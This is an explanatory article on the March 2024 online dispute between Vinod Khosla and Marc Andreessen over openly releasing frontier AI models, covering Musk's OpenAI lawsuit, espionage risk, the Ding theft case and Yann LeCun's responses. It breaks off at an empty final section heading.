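# Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen's 2024 argument over open-sourcing frontier AI models

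## Who were the two men, and what was the dispute about?

In early March 2024 the venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued on the social network X over whether companies should openly release their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Khosla thought that open release would help China, and he compared work on AI to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Andreessen thought that companies of any size and independent programmers should be free to pursue AI. The argument ran over a weekend and drew in Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, saw the argument as a small version of the wider debate about open AI, while granting that it could look like online sniping between rich men.

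Both men founded technology companies before they became investors. Khosla co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and founded Khosla Ventures in 2004, according to Beltran (2023), in *Vinod Khosla sees risk ahead*. Andreessen co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, while at the University of Illinois. Mosaic became the basis of Netscape, which he co-founded, and he later co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). By 2023 he was also known as an essayist, and Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* introduced him as "a public intellectual of sorts".

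### Open and closed models

The models in dispute consist mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples until the model can turn an input, such as a question, into a useful output. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. They also avoid the cost of training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models.

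The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Customers use the model through an app or a paid programming interface, and the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights.

"Open source" is a stricter term from software, where it means that the author publishes the source code and lets others use, study, change and share it. Bengio and colleagues point out that most models called open source do not meet this definition, because their developers withhold the training code and data. Meta's Llama models also come with restrictive licence terms. Khosla and Andreessen both used "open source" loosely enough to include open weights. SIIA (2024), a software industry trade association, quoted a US agency's remark that "open" and "widely available" are "terms without clear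 definition or consensus".

Much of the case against releasing a powerful model is that nobody can take the release back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the weights can pass them on by other means. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B. The French company Mistral released this model through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass files directly to one another, so that no single party controls their spread. A developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though the agency concedes that such terms can be hard to enforce. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version if someone later finds a flaw.

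Safeguards are also much weaker once a model's weights are public. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that screens its answers, and anyone running a private copy can leave the filter off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this kind of safeguard trivial to disable. Others come from training the model to decline dangerous requests. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, can undo this at a small fraction of the original training cost. Users also find prompts that get around closed models' rules, so the difference is one of degree, but it is still large because the developer of a closed model can see an attack and respond to it.

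The same properties account for the benefits. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. Researchers can examine the model directly, and programmers can adapt it to a language that its developer neglected. But Chinese laboratories and the Chinese state can obtain the model too, which matters most to someone who worries mainly about China.

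On 26 February 2024, only days before Andreessen and Khosla started arguing, NTIA requested comments on powerful models with widely available weights, as part of a study that an executive order on AI had required. A restriction on open release was therefore a real possibility at the time. That July, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government embrace open models and actively monitor the risks of powerful ones.

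### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

The argument began with a lawsuit to which neither investor was a party. Elon Musk had helped start OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015. On 29 February 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a California court. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) alleges that Musk, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" with two parts. The first was that OpenAI would be a non-profit developing, for the benefit of humanity, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with intelligence for as wide a range of tasks as a human's. The second was that OpenAI would be open-source, limited only by safety, and would not keep its technology secret for commercial reasons.

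Musk cited as written support OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, under which the company "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek" and "when applicable" give the company considerable discretion, and a reader who was not present in 2015 could take them as an aspiration.

Musk alleged that OpenAI became less open in stages. At first, he said, the company gave the public free access to its designs, models and code. In 2020 it licensed its language model GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, but it still published a detailed paper on the model's internals and training data, which allowed others to build similar models. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published no scientific description of the design. Musk alleged "on information and belief" that the secrecy had commercial motives, meaning that he believed this but did not claim to know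 it at first hand.

As the GPT-3 episode shows, a company can publish how a model works without releasing its weights, and a person could consistently want the papers published and the weights kept private. The dispute was ambiguous throughout about which kind of openness was at issue. Much of Musk's complaint about GPT-4 was that OpenAI had not published how it worked, whereas Khosla and Andreessen soon moved on to whether the technology should be available to everyone.

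OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in its court reply, Fortune (2024) reported. It also produced old emails in which Musk agreed that the technology should be closed and that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, according to The Peak's *The billionaires are fighting about AI again*. By then Musk was running a competitor, xAI, and within days he announced that he would make its chatbot, Grok, open source.

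The case later moved to a federal court. *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the trial opened on 27 April 2026, after Musk's lawyers had dropped all but two of their claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that on 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

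Khosla entered the argument by posting in support of Altman and calling the lawsuits "a massive distraction" from reaching AGI and its benefits. Andreessen replied by accusing him of "lobbying to ban open source", though Khosla's post had not mentioned open source. Confino suggests that Andreessen objected to the support for OpenAI because the company had abandoned its earlier openness, which would explain why he raised the subject. Khosla had also publicly opposed open models by then.

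### What each man had invested

Khosla Ventures invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, at a valuation of $1 billion. Khosla told Fortune in March 2026 that this was twice as large as any initial investment he had made in 40 years. He sent his investors a letter of apology, the only one in the firm's history, in which he admitted how foolhardy the investment looked. By March 2026, OpenAI's valuation had reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

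Khosla gave a geopolitical reason for the bet. Google was strong in AI, but the Chinese company Baidu had opened a facility near Google's headquarters and was recruiting engineers there, and he thought "there needed to be another AI effort in the West", as Lichtenberg quotes him. He was recalling this seven years later, after the bet had paid off enormously, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking in 2019, though it agrees with what he was saying publicly in 2023.

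a16z, meanwhile, had invested in Mistral, the company that released Mixtral over BitTorrent. The Peak compared the two firms' holdings that same month and noted that both investors had money at stake. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, whose Llama models were among the best-known open-weight models of the time. That tie differed from a fund's stake in a start-up because a director has a legal duty to the company's interests, but it also connected him to a business that had chosen open release.

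### What each man had said before March 2024

In the spring of 2023 thousands of people, including Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. Khosla opposed it. He told Bloomberg that May that the United States should not assume it would still lead in 20 years, and that China had an edge because it could "take many more risks, make many more errors". He thought that democracy and freedom of speech depended on winning. He also said he "80% suspect[ed]" that Musk wanted the pause to catch up. *A top venture capitalist says China’s ability to take risks* (Prakash, 2023) collects these remarks, which concern the speed of research, not open release. Andreessen also wanted to outrun China, and that goal does not by itself commit anyone to secrecy.

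Khosla had made the connection by 15 November 2023, when he spoke at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. He said the United States was in a "techno-economic war" with China, meaning a contest in which leadership in AI brings economic and political influence. He said he would ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok "in a nano-second". Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* reported that he was also "firmly against open-source AI models" because of the risk from China. That wording is the interviewer's summary, and it is unclear from it whether Khosla meant every open model or only the most capable ones. The difference matters because a ban on all of them would affect university projects and small companies that have nothing China lacks.

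A month later, at a Fortune conference in San Francisco, Khosla said that the risk from China was "orders of magnitude" higher than the risk of "sentient AI killing us", as Gordon and Murray (2023) quote him in *Billionaire tech investor Vinod Khosla says he's more worried about China*. He rated the danger from sentient AI about the same as that of an asteroid destroying the planet. He gave a 95% probability that Chinese bots would be influential in the 2024 US election, and when asked whether he agreed with the government's ban on exporting advanced chips and AI software to China, he answered "Absolutely", Beltran reports. That answer fits his view of open models. Advanced chips are valuable partly for training models, so it would be strange to withhold the chips and then publish the trained models.

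Khosla dismissed the people who feared that AI would escape human control, so his objection to open release did not rest on that fear. Andreessen dismissed them too, writing in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone, because it is not alive. He also wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023), a view Khosla might have expressed himself.

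Andreessen drew the opposite conclusion about openness. He wanted American companies of every size to build AI as aggressively as they could, and open-source AI to spread without legal barriers, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*. His main domestic worry was regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. He expected the large AI companies to exaggerate AI's dangers to win a "government-protect[ed] cartel". Freely available models would make such a cartel harder to maintain, because customers and programmers would have alternatives.

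That same month, Stratechery's interviewer raised with Andreessen the obvious tension between fearing Chinese dominance and wanting to give the technology away. Andreessen answered that secrecy had already failed. He assumed that Chinese spies had penetrated all the American laboratories and that China was getting "nightly updates of everything anyway", perhaps through a contract cleaner with a USB drive. If he was right, open release would give China little it did not already have, while everyone else would gain. But he offered no evidence for this assumption, and as late as December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Their finding does not refute him, because successful espionage may stay hidden.

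He was less absolute about hardware. If the United States could keep China five years behind in advanced chips, he said, "fair enough". He made the nuclear comparison here, some nine months before Khosla did, saying that a government can try to restrict the machines that make chips, just as it can try to restrict plutonium and centrifuges. He pointed out that China had got the bomb anyway, and he expected it to get around the chip controls too.

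## What did Khosla and Andreessen say, and do their arguments hold?

On Saturday 2 March 2024, Khosla wrote two posts defending OpenAI. In one he said he had known Sam Altman since the company's early days and fully supported him. In the other he attributed Musk's lawsuit to "sour grapes" and added that "if you can't innovate, litigate". Press accounts differ over which post started the argument. Newcomer (2024), in *New Partners at Khosla Ventures + Vinod Khosla Scraps on X*, begins with the sour-grapes post, and Confino begins with the supportive one. According to Quartz, Andreessen was answering the supportive post when he wrote "Vinod is lobbying to ban open source".

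That sentence included no example of lobbying. Khosla replied the same day and did not deny the charge. He asked Andreessen, "would you open source the manhattan project?" He wrote that AI was more serious for national security because the United States was in a "tech economic war with China" that it had to win. He called this a matter of patriotism, "not slogans".

Garfinkle (2024) reported in *Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla are tussling over a future* that Andreessen responded with a still from the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* in which the physicist sits naked on a sofa. It is unclear whether he posted it before or after his long reply of Sunday 3 March. In that reply he assumed, "for discussion", that AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943 and that the danger was the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it. Anyone who believed this, he wrote, would expect OpenAI, his example, to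 have security vetting "for everyone from the CEO to the cook", monthly polygraph tests, constant internal surveillance and hardened buildings with armed guards. Instead, he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and said spies could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. He himself assumed that China had penetrated every American AI laboratory and was getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". He concluded that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized".

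Business Insider read this largely as a sincere argument that such important technology should not depend on a few people in San Francisco to protect it. But Andreessen replied to his own post the same day, "Of course every part of this is absurd." AI "isn't nukes, it's math", he wrote. He argued that companies of all sizes, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to pursue it, and that the state should not nationalise AI companies either "de jure or de facto". Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, confirms that Andreessen did not want the government to intervene and was mocking people like Khosla, whom he called "AI authoritarians". It would also have been odd for him to want OpenAI nationalised, since his firm had bought some of its shares from earlier holders, according to Garfinkle.

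Khosla agreed that the government should help protect all state-of-the-art AI from hackers and should make such protection compulsory. He also wrote that nobody should slow such AI down, because enemy states were a far bigger danger. Confino quotes these replies without dates, after a 3 March post in which Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's secrets, so it is unclear whether Khosla had seen the "absurd" post when he agreed, or whether he thought Andreessen was making a serious proposal.

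By Monday 4 March the two were discussing alignment, which here meant the values that developers build into a model. Khosla asked which groups would decide those values. Andreessen suggested "crazed activist lunatics" at a few giant technology companies in Northern California and Washington State. Confino counts this as common ground, though they agreed more on the question than on the answer. Andreessen saw the prospect of a few companies choosing everyone's values as a reason to have many freely available models. Khosla had just written that the future of the world's values depended on winning against China. They were still posting on Monday evening, after most of the press accounts had appeared.

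### Khosla's case for secrecy

Khosla's posts are too short to contain much of an argument, but he gave the reasoning behind them in an undated essay, *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*. The first two steps below and part of the third come from the essay, and the rest comes from the posts.

1. The country that leads in AI over the next two decades will spread its technology, its influence and therefore its values around the world.
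2. China is trying to become that country, and its success would be worse than the risks of AI itself.
3. The West should therefore do what it takes to stay ahead, which includes keeping its best technology from China.
4. Openly releasing a state-of-the-art model gives it to China.
5. So American companies should not openly release state-of-the-art models.

To support the first step, Khosla says he expects AI to be capable of up to "80% of 80%", or 64%, of economically valuable human work within twenty years. The leading country could then gain influence by exporting nearly free AI doctors and teachers. To support the second, he cites China's 14th five-year plan and imagines Chinese bots holding private conversations with Western voters to influence them. He wants "wartime mobilization" in response, and specifically proposes a law to bring in technical talent, strong export controls and a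 bar on foreign companies opening AI research offices in the United States.

The essay does not mention open source. The fourth step is true in the narrow sense that anyone in China can download a public file, but the conclusion also requires that China gain more from the release than the United States and its allies do, and that it not already have something equally good. Khosla argued for neither condition. Both are plausible for the very best models, because a lab that is behind catches up at once when the leader publishes, while the leader gains only some outside help. They are much less plausible for a model that Chinese labs can already match, so the argument gives little support to a general ban on open models.

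The essay also fits awkwardly with the posts. Khosla opposes aggressive AI regulation because the West could lose its momentum, yet a legal ban on releasing frontier models would be fairly aggressive regulation, and it would fall on American companies such as Meta. He may never have wanted a ban, since he asked what Andreessen would do, and a company can keep its weights private without any law. Or he may distinguish rules that slow research from rules about who gets the results, as export controls do. That distinction is reasonable but not clean, because American universities and start-ups build on released weights and would lose time without them.

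Khosla's rejection of a global treaty on AI as "a fool's errand" also fits awkwardly with his comparison of AI to the bomb. He argues that nobody could enforce a treaty because AI "lacks the verifiability of nuclear and biowarfare technologies when deployed". Inspectors can look for reactors and enrichment plants, whereas a model is a file. If Khosla is right, he has more reason to want secrecy, since there are fewer other ways to restrain AI. But he also has less reason to expect it to work, because an American official who cannot tell which model a Chinese data centre is running cannot tell whether it is a stolen American one.

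### Andreessen's reductio

Andreessen's long post and its sequel together form a reductio ad absurdum, in which someone accepts an opponent's claim temporarily and derives something unacceptable from it:

1. Suppose that AI is like the atomic bomb and that the danger is China getting it.
2. Then AI laboratories need the security of the Manhattan Project.
3. They have nothing like it, so the government must take them over.
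4. But nationalising them would be absurd.
5. So AI is not like the atomic bomb.

The argument's form is valid, but its third step is weak. A government that considers a company's secrets vital can require the company to protect them, and help it do so, without owning it. Even the Manhattan Project relied on private contractors such as DuPont, a chemical company that built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford under contract to the army. Khosla's proposal that the government provide and require cyber protection is a mild version of the same arrangement, and I think it is enough to answer the demand for nationalisation.

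By proposing compulsory security, Khosla concedes that the laboratories whose secrets he wants to keep are not secure enough now. He mentions only cyber protection, but Andreessen's example was a bribed cleaner, whom a firewall would not stop. Giant companies could also afford compulsory security more easily than start-ups or universities could, so Khosla avoids nationalisation by moving towards the government-protected cartel that Andreessen feared.

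The fourth step depends on who is listening. Somebody who believes that AI is like the bomb could accept nationalisation without finding it absurd. Khosla, a large investor in OpenAI, was unlikely to accept it, so the argument is stronger against him than against the comparison itself. Nationalisation has also since come to look less far-fetched. Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* describes people in the business who fear it, and people rarely fear an outcome they consider too absurd to happen.

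The lack of armed guards shows that OpenAI and its backers were not acting as if they had a bomb to protect. This may mean they did not believe the comparison, but it does not make the comparison false, because people can be careless with dangerous things.

### Does openness improve security?

Andreessen had made a more direct case for openness about a month earlier, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen at a conference held by Andreessen's firm. Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024) gives the recording date as 30 January. The interview was public by 14 March, when New Savanna's blog post *Andreessen on Open Source AI* (2024) reprinted this part of it.

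Cowen asked why open-source AI mattered for national security. Andreessen said there were many reasons but gave only one, from the history of computer security. Some programmers used to hide their source code so that attackers could not find its flaws, an approach known as "security through obscurity". But the flaws remain, and anyone who steals the code, which Andreessen thought was easy to do, has "a complete index of all the problems". He said it was better to publish the code, let many people look for flaws, and design the program to stay secure even when attackers can read it.

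This is a respectable argument about software, but it doesn't address Khosla's worry. It concerns whether an attacker can break into a system that other people are using. Publishing a web browser's code may well make the browser safer for everyone, and nobody minds that it also gives China the browser. Khosla's whole objection to publishing a frontier model was that China would have it and use it.

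The argument also applies only partly to model weights. Programmers can find mistakes in source code by reading it, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Outside researchers do find flaws in open-weight models by experimenting on them, but many users may keep running the flawed copies. And software that is safe to publish still depends on a secret, such as a password or an encryption key, and for Khosla's purposes the weights are more like that key than like the code.

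### Possible theft and certain release

Andreessen's other argument, that open release gives China nothing new if its spies already have everything, does address Khosla's worry, but its strength depends on how likely theft is. Let L be the harm to the United States if China obtains a model, and let p be the probability that China steals the model if its developer keeps it closed. The expected harm is pL for a closed model and L for an open one, so release adds (1 − p)L. If p is close to 1, as Andreessen assumed, release adds almost nothing, and even modest benefits to others would justify it. If p is one half, the benefits have to exceed half of L.

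Vetting staff and locking down computers would lower p, so poor security is at least as much a reason to improve security as to publish. A thief may also get an incomplete copy, or get it months late, and has to hide where it came from, while open release gives a working model on the same day to every Chinese company and to every other government and criminal group. However, the total theft that Andreessen imagined would include research and training code, which developers usually withhold when they release weights.

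### What is known about theft

The cleaner with the USB device seems to be a stock example of Andreessen's. He had used it in 2023 and again in the Cowen interview, without citing an actual case either time.

On 6 March 2024, three days after his long post, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing AI technology while secretly working with two companies based in China (Fortune, 2024). According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded it to his own computer. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he applied for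 a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai.

The files described Google's custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They would help somebody build a data centre for training large models, but the trade secrets the department lists do not include a model's weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for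 stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge wrote that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

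The Ding case gives Andreessen some support. An ordinary employee with little skill at stealing took thousands of pages from one of the world's richest technology companies over about a year. But the case doesn't show that anyone downloads everything nightly, and the court did not find that Ding was working for the Chinese state. Court cases are also a biased sample, since they mostly involve thieves clumsy enough to get caught, and a skilled intelligence service might leave no public trace.

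Later evidence supports Andreessen's view that the laboratories are vulnerable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies' protection of their weights at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that the companies were recruiting from US intelligence agencies to improve their defences. If those defences are still this weak after more than two years of warnings, they were probably no stronger in March 2024.

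Despite this vulnerability, no theft of a leading model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, so the evidence supports a p well above zero but doesn't show that it is close to 1. Chinese companies can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own models on its answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), describes this happening on a large scale.

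### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Khosla's question is effective because almost everyone would answer no, but the reasons for that answer only partly apply to AI. One difference strengthens his argument, because publishing a model's weights gives away more of the finished product than publishing a bomb design would. A bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, while weights need only computer hardware that many organisations own or can rent.

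AI also differs from the atomic bomb in having many civilian uses, including those in Khosla's own essay, and this weakens his argument. Nobody outside a government had a use for an atomic bomb in 1943, so secrecy deprived the public of very little. Khosla could correctly reply that a closed company can sell its AI doctor without publishing the weights, but that does not help a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company.

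AI secrets also lose their value sooner than nuclear secrets. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, but a frontier model becomes ordinary as better ones appear. This fits Khosla's focus on state-of-the-art models and suggests a compromise in which companies release models after a delay. Neither man proposed this in the posts that reporters quoted.

The United States also had much more control over the bomb in 1943 than over AI in 2024. Andreessen told Cowen that the leading open-source AI company was Mistral, which is French. An American decision to keep models closed would not have bound Mistral.

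Andreessen's summary of the difference, that AI is math, fairly describes what a file of weights contains. It does not settle much, because a bomb design is also only information until someone builds from it, and the dispute is about what people can do with the file.

The history of the Manhattan Project counts against both men's arguments. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Hetzner notes that the secrets they stole helped the Soviet Union build its own arsenal quickly. Khosla's model of secrecy therefore failed against the most important rival, despite the guards and vetting that Andreessen listed. But Andreessen's reasoning about penetrated laboratories implies that the United States should then have published its bomb designs for everyone else, and it did not.

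## How did others receive the exchange?

Musk replied to Andreessen's long post the day it appeared, writing of OpenAI, "It would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP." Hetzner treated this as support for Andreessen's warning about spies, but Musk was suing OpenAI and running a competitor, and he had left the company years earlier. His remark also fits either side of the argument, since easy theft could mean that OpenAI needs better protection, as Khosla concluded, or that secrecy has already failed, as Andreessen did.

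"No one is asking for closed-source AI to be banned," Yann LeCun wrote, but some people were pressing governments hard to "ban (or limit)" open models. He said one group of them appealed to military and economic security and another to "the fantasy of existential risk". His post, as Confino quotes it, named nobody. Confino connects LeCun's point with regulatory capture, which Andreessen also feared.

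*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024), a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several proposals to limit open models, including export controls, licensing rules and liability for developers. It also mentions SB 1047, a California bill that was advancing that summer. LeCun's phrase "or limit" covers all of these, though most fall far short of a ban. Confino judged that neither camp wanted to ban open or closed research completely.

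LeCun was right that only one side was asking for restrictions, but this doesn't show that the restrictions were unreasonable. A company that keeps its weights private doesn't stop anyone else from publishing, so supporters of open models don't need to ban closed ones. Supporters of secrecy do need restrictions, because one company can defeat the whole effort by publishing a comparable model.

### LeCun's answer in May 2024

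LeCun wrote about Khosla again two months later, saying that Khosla could clearly profit from a closed approach to AI, but that he did not think this was Khosla's main reason for opposing open frontier models. He said Khosla was "genuinely worried about China getting its hands on it" and called the worry "misguided". Benzinga's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Clashes With Early OpenAI Investor Vinod Khosla*, which the site produced partly with AI software, put the remark about profit in its headline. It said LeCun attributed Khosla's view to money, which is close to the opposite of what he wrote.

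LeCun's first reason was that Chinese scientists and engineers are talented and can innovate without American help. This is a good reply to the claim that secrecy would leave China without strong AI, but Khosla's concern was who would lead, and even talented people save time when they can start from someone else's model. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed many people with its models, LeCun wrote that open-source models were surpassing proprietary ones, and that it was wrong to conclude that China was surpassing the United States (post reproduced in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He credited DeepSeek with new ideas, but also said that it had profited from Llama and PyTorch, a toolkit for building models, both of which came from Meta. DeepSeek's case therefore supports LeCun's point about Chinese talent as well as Khosla's point about the help that open release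 gives. LeCun didn't count that help as a loss, because DeepSeek had published its work and everyone could use it in turn. Khosla could reply that the Chinese army would not share what it built.

He also argued that the Chinese government feared losing control of AI more than democratic governments did. Censorship may well slow AI's spread inside China and so reduce the country's gains from it. But a government that keeps chatbots from its citizens can still use them itself, which is enough for Khosla's example of bots influencing Western voters.

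LeCun also argued that secrecy would keep people around the world from having a wide choice of AI assistants, which he thought was possible only if many groups could fine-tune open models for themselves. *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, from the Spanish business school IESE, gives more of his reasoning. He compares a variety of models to a diverse press, in which outlets with different biases check one another, and he expects AI models to control what people see online much more than operating systems do now. Andreessen's complaint about "activist lunatics" at a few companies expresses a similar concern. These arguments are a reason to accept some gain to China in exchange for a wider choice of AI, but they don't show that the gain would be small.

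IESE also quotes a post in which Khosla conceded part of the case for openness. He wrote that anyone who wanted the fastest possible progress should "throw your work into the hand of the greatest number of people". He called that the right approach for basic science, but added, "This is the Manhattan Project." LeCun, describing his testimony to the US Senate, credited openness with keeping the United States ahead. Khosla and LeCun therefore agreed that openness speeds up research, but disagreed about whether it speeds up American research more than Chinese research. Neither offered a measurement.

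### The exchange of November 2024

LeCun and Khosla argued again that autumn. Mukesh (2024), in *'My Investment In OpenAI Has No Impact On My Opinions'*, reported on 3 November that LeCun had answered a post by Khosla about AI models. LeCun called Khosla "a great guy" who was "quite paranoid about China" and "heavily invested in OpenAI", and said that this made Khosla's scepticism of open models understandable. In May LeCun had largely set the investment aside, but now he gave it the same weight as Khosla's fear of China.

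Khosla accepted half of this. "I am paranoid about China," he wrote, but he said his investment did not affect his opinions, just as his tax status did not affect his views about tax. He had lobbied for higher taxes on carried interest, the share of a fund's profits that its managers keep, although the National Venture Capital Association opposed them. He also favoured redistributing income, and said he separated what was good for him from what he thought was good for the country.

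Another reply was that Sun had "instigated open source more than anyone", for example with NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, and that "our company Gitlab", which makes tools for programmers, had done so too. Mukesh's article is unclear about who wrote this, but it must have been Khosla, Sun's co-founder.

The tax example is decent evidence that Khosla will sometimes argue against his own financial interest. It can't show that he does so about AI, and few people can reliably tell how far money has shaped their own opinions. His involvement with Sun and GitLab shows that he isn't hostile to open source in general. But he had a stake in both, so a critic could say that he has favoured openness where it suited his companies and secrecy where it suited OpenAI.

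LeCun's answer was friendly. He said they agreed on almost every issue, but that the benefits of open models "far outweigh" the risks of China and other rivals having them. He wrote that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, were not a "doomsday device" but "more like Linux or Wikipedia". Linux is a free operating system that anyone may copy and change.

Linux is a more awkward example than LeCun may have intended, because armed forces use it too. Dahlgren notes that American warships and missile-warning satellites run on systems derived from it. The comparison still shows that a country can benefit from a free technology that its rivals also have. Whether that holds for a frontier model depends on how much damage a rival could do with one, which is what Khosla and LeCun originally disagreed about.

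Dahlgren suggests comparing AI models to public-key cryptography, a way of sending secret messages without first sharing a secret key. This seems a better comparison than either the bomb or Wikipedia. The United States restricted the technology during the Cold War but later repealed the restrictions. Cryptography has real military value, but it also turned out to have enormous civilian benefits, and online banking and commerce now depend on it. Dahlgren leaves open whether AI models are more like cryptography or nuclear weapons.

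### How much does self-interest matter?

LeCun was not a neutral judge of Khosla's finances, since his employer was giving away models that competed with OpenAI's. A good free model makes customers less willing to pay for a closed one. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if Chinese open models succeed, the closed start-ups will struggle to justify their valuations with their apps and infrastructure alone. Artzi, a Cornell professor, discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind, another AI company.

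Andreessen had financial interests on both sides. His ties to Meta and Mistral favoured open models, but his firm's OpenAI shares would presumably lose value if free models caught up. It is hard to say whether he stood to gain or lose overall from open models without knowing the size of each holding.

A financial interest can also result from a belief. An investor who thinks the West needs a strong closed laboratory will tend to put money into one, and then look biased when he defends it. The evidence for this is strongest for LeCun. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2, and LeCun argued vehemently for release before Mark Zuckerberg agreed. So he helped create the company policy he later seemed to be defending. He has since left Meta, which has become less open, and he still accuses companies such as Anthropic of lobbying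 to make open source illegal.

Whether a released model helps China more than America does not depend on who owns shares in OpenAI. Motives matter more for claims that a reader has to take on trust, such as Andreessen's assumption that Chinese spies already had everything, LeCun's report of heavy lobbying, and Khosla's statement that enemy states were a danger "orders of magnitude" bigger. All three men had reasons to believe their own claims, so a reader should want independent evidence for each.

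IESE is similarly suspicious of proposals to license powerful models, which it finds "hard to distinguish from maximal value capture by the incumbents". The warning about who would benefit is fair, but safety rules, including worthwhile ones, often favour large companies that can afford to comply, so the benefit to incumbents doesn't prove that the danger is invented. Khosla also didn't propose a licence in the posts that reporters quoted.

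### Press coverage

Several reporters were at least as interested in the spectacle as in the arguments. Newcomer titled its account "Tech Overlords Brawl on X Over AI" and ran it below the news that Khosla's firm had hired three partners. Business Insider wrote that the affair had revived the "savior complex" of Silicon Valley's biggest personalities and given them an excuse to moralise. Hetzner's headline described OpenAI as a tempting target for Chinese espionage. The article opened by describing Andreessen as worried, though it later explained that he did not want the government to step in. It also reported his complaint that India had begun requiring companies to get a ministry's approval before deploying AI, which is much closer to what he feared.

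Garfinkle found it odd that two investors in the same company were fighting in public when they could have called each other. She offered three explanations: the quarrel was useful publicity, the men cared passionately about a real issue, or they were as anxious about the future of AI as everyone else. All three could be true at once, and nothing the two men wrote rules any of them out. She also described the dispute as intellectual, "even religious".

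The journalist Om Malik, who first interviewed Khosla in the late 1990s, wrote on om.co that the argument was "classic Vinod". He admired Khosla for speaking his mind and always standing up for the companies he had backed, but that loyalty is also a reason for caution when Khosla defends OpenAI, one of those companies.

IESE paid more attention to the substance. It found it interesting that Khosla compared AI to the Manhattan Project without concluding that the government should nationalise AI. It also raised the practical problem that training is expensive and a company that gives its models away must find the money elsewhere.

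### Safety and policy writers

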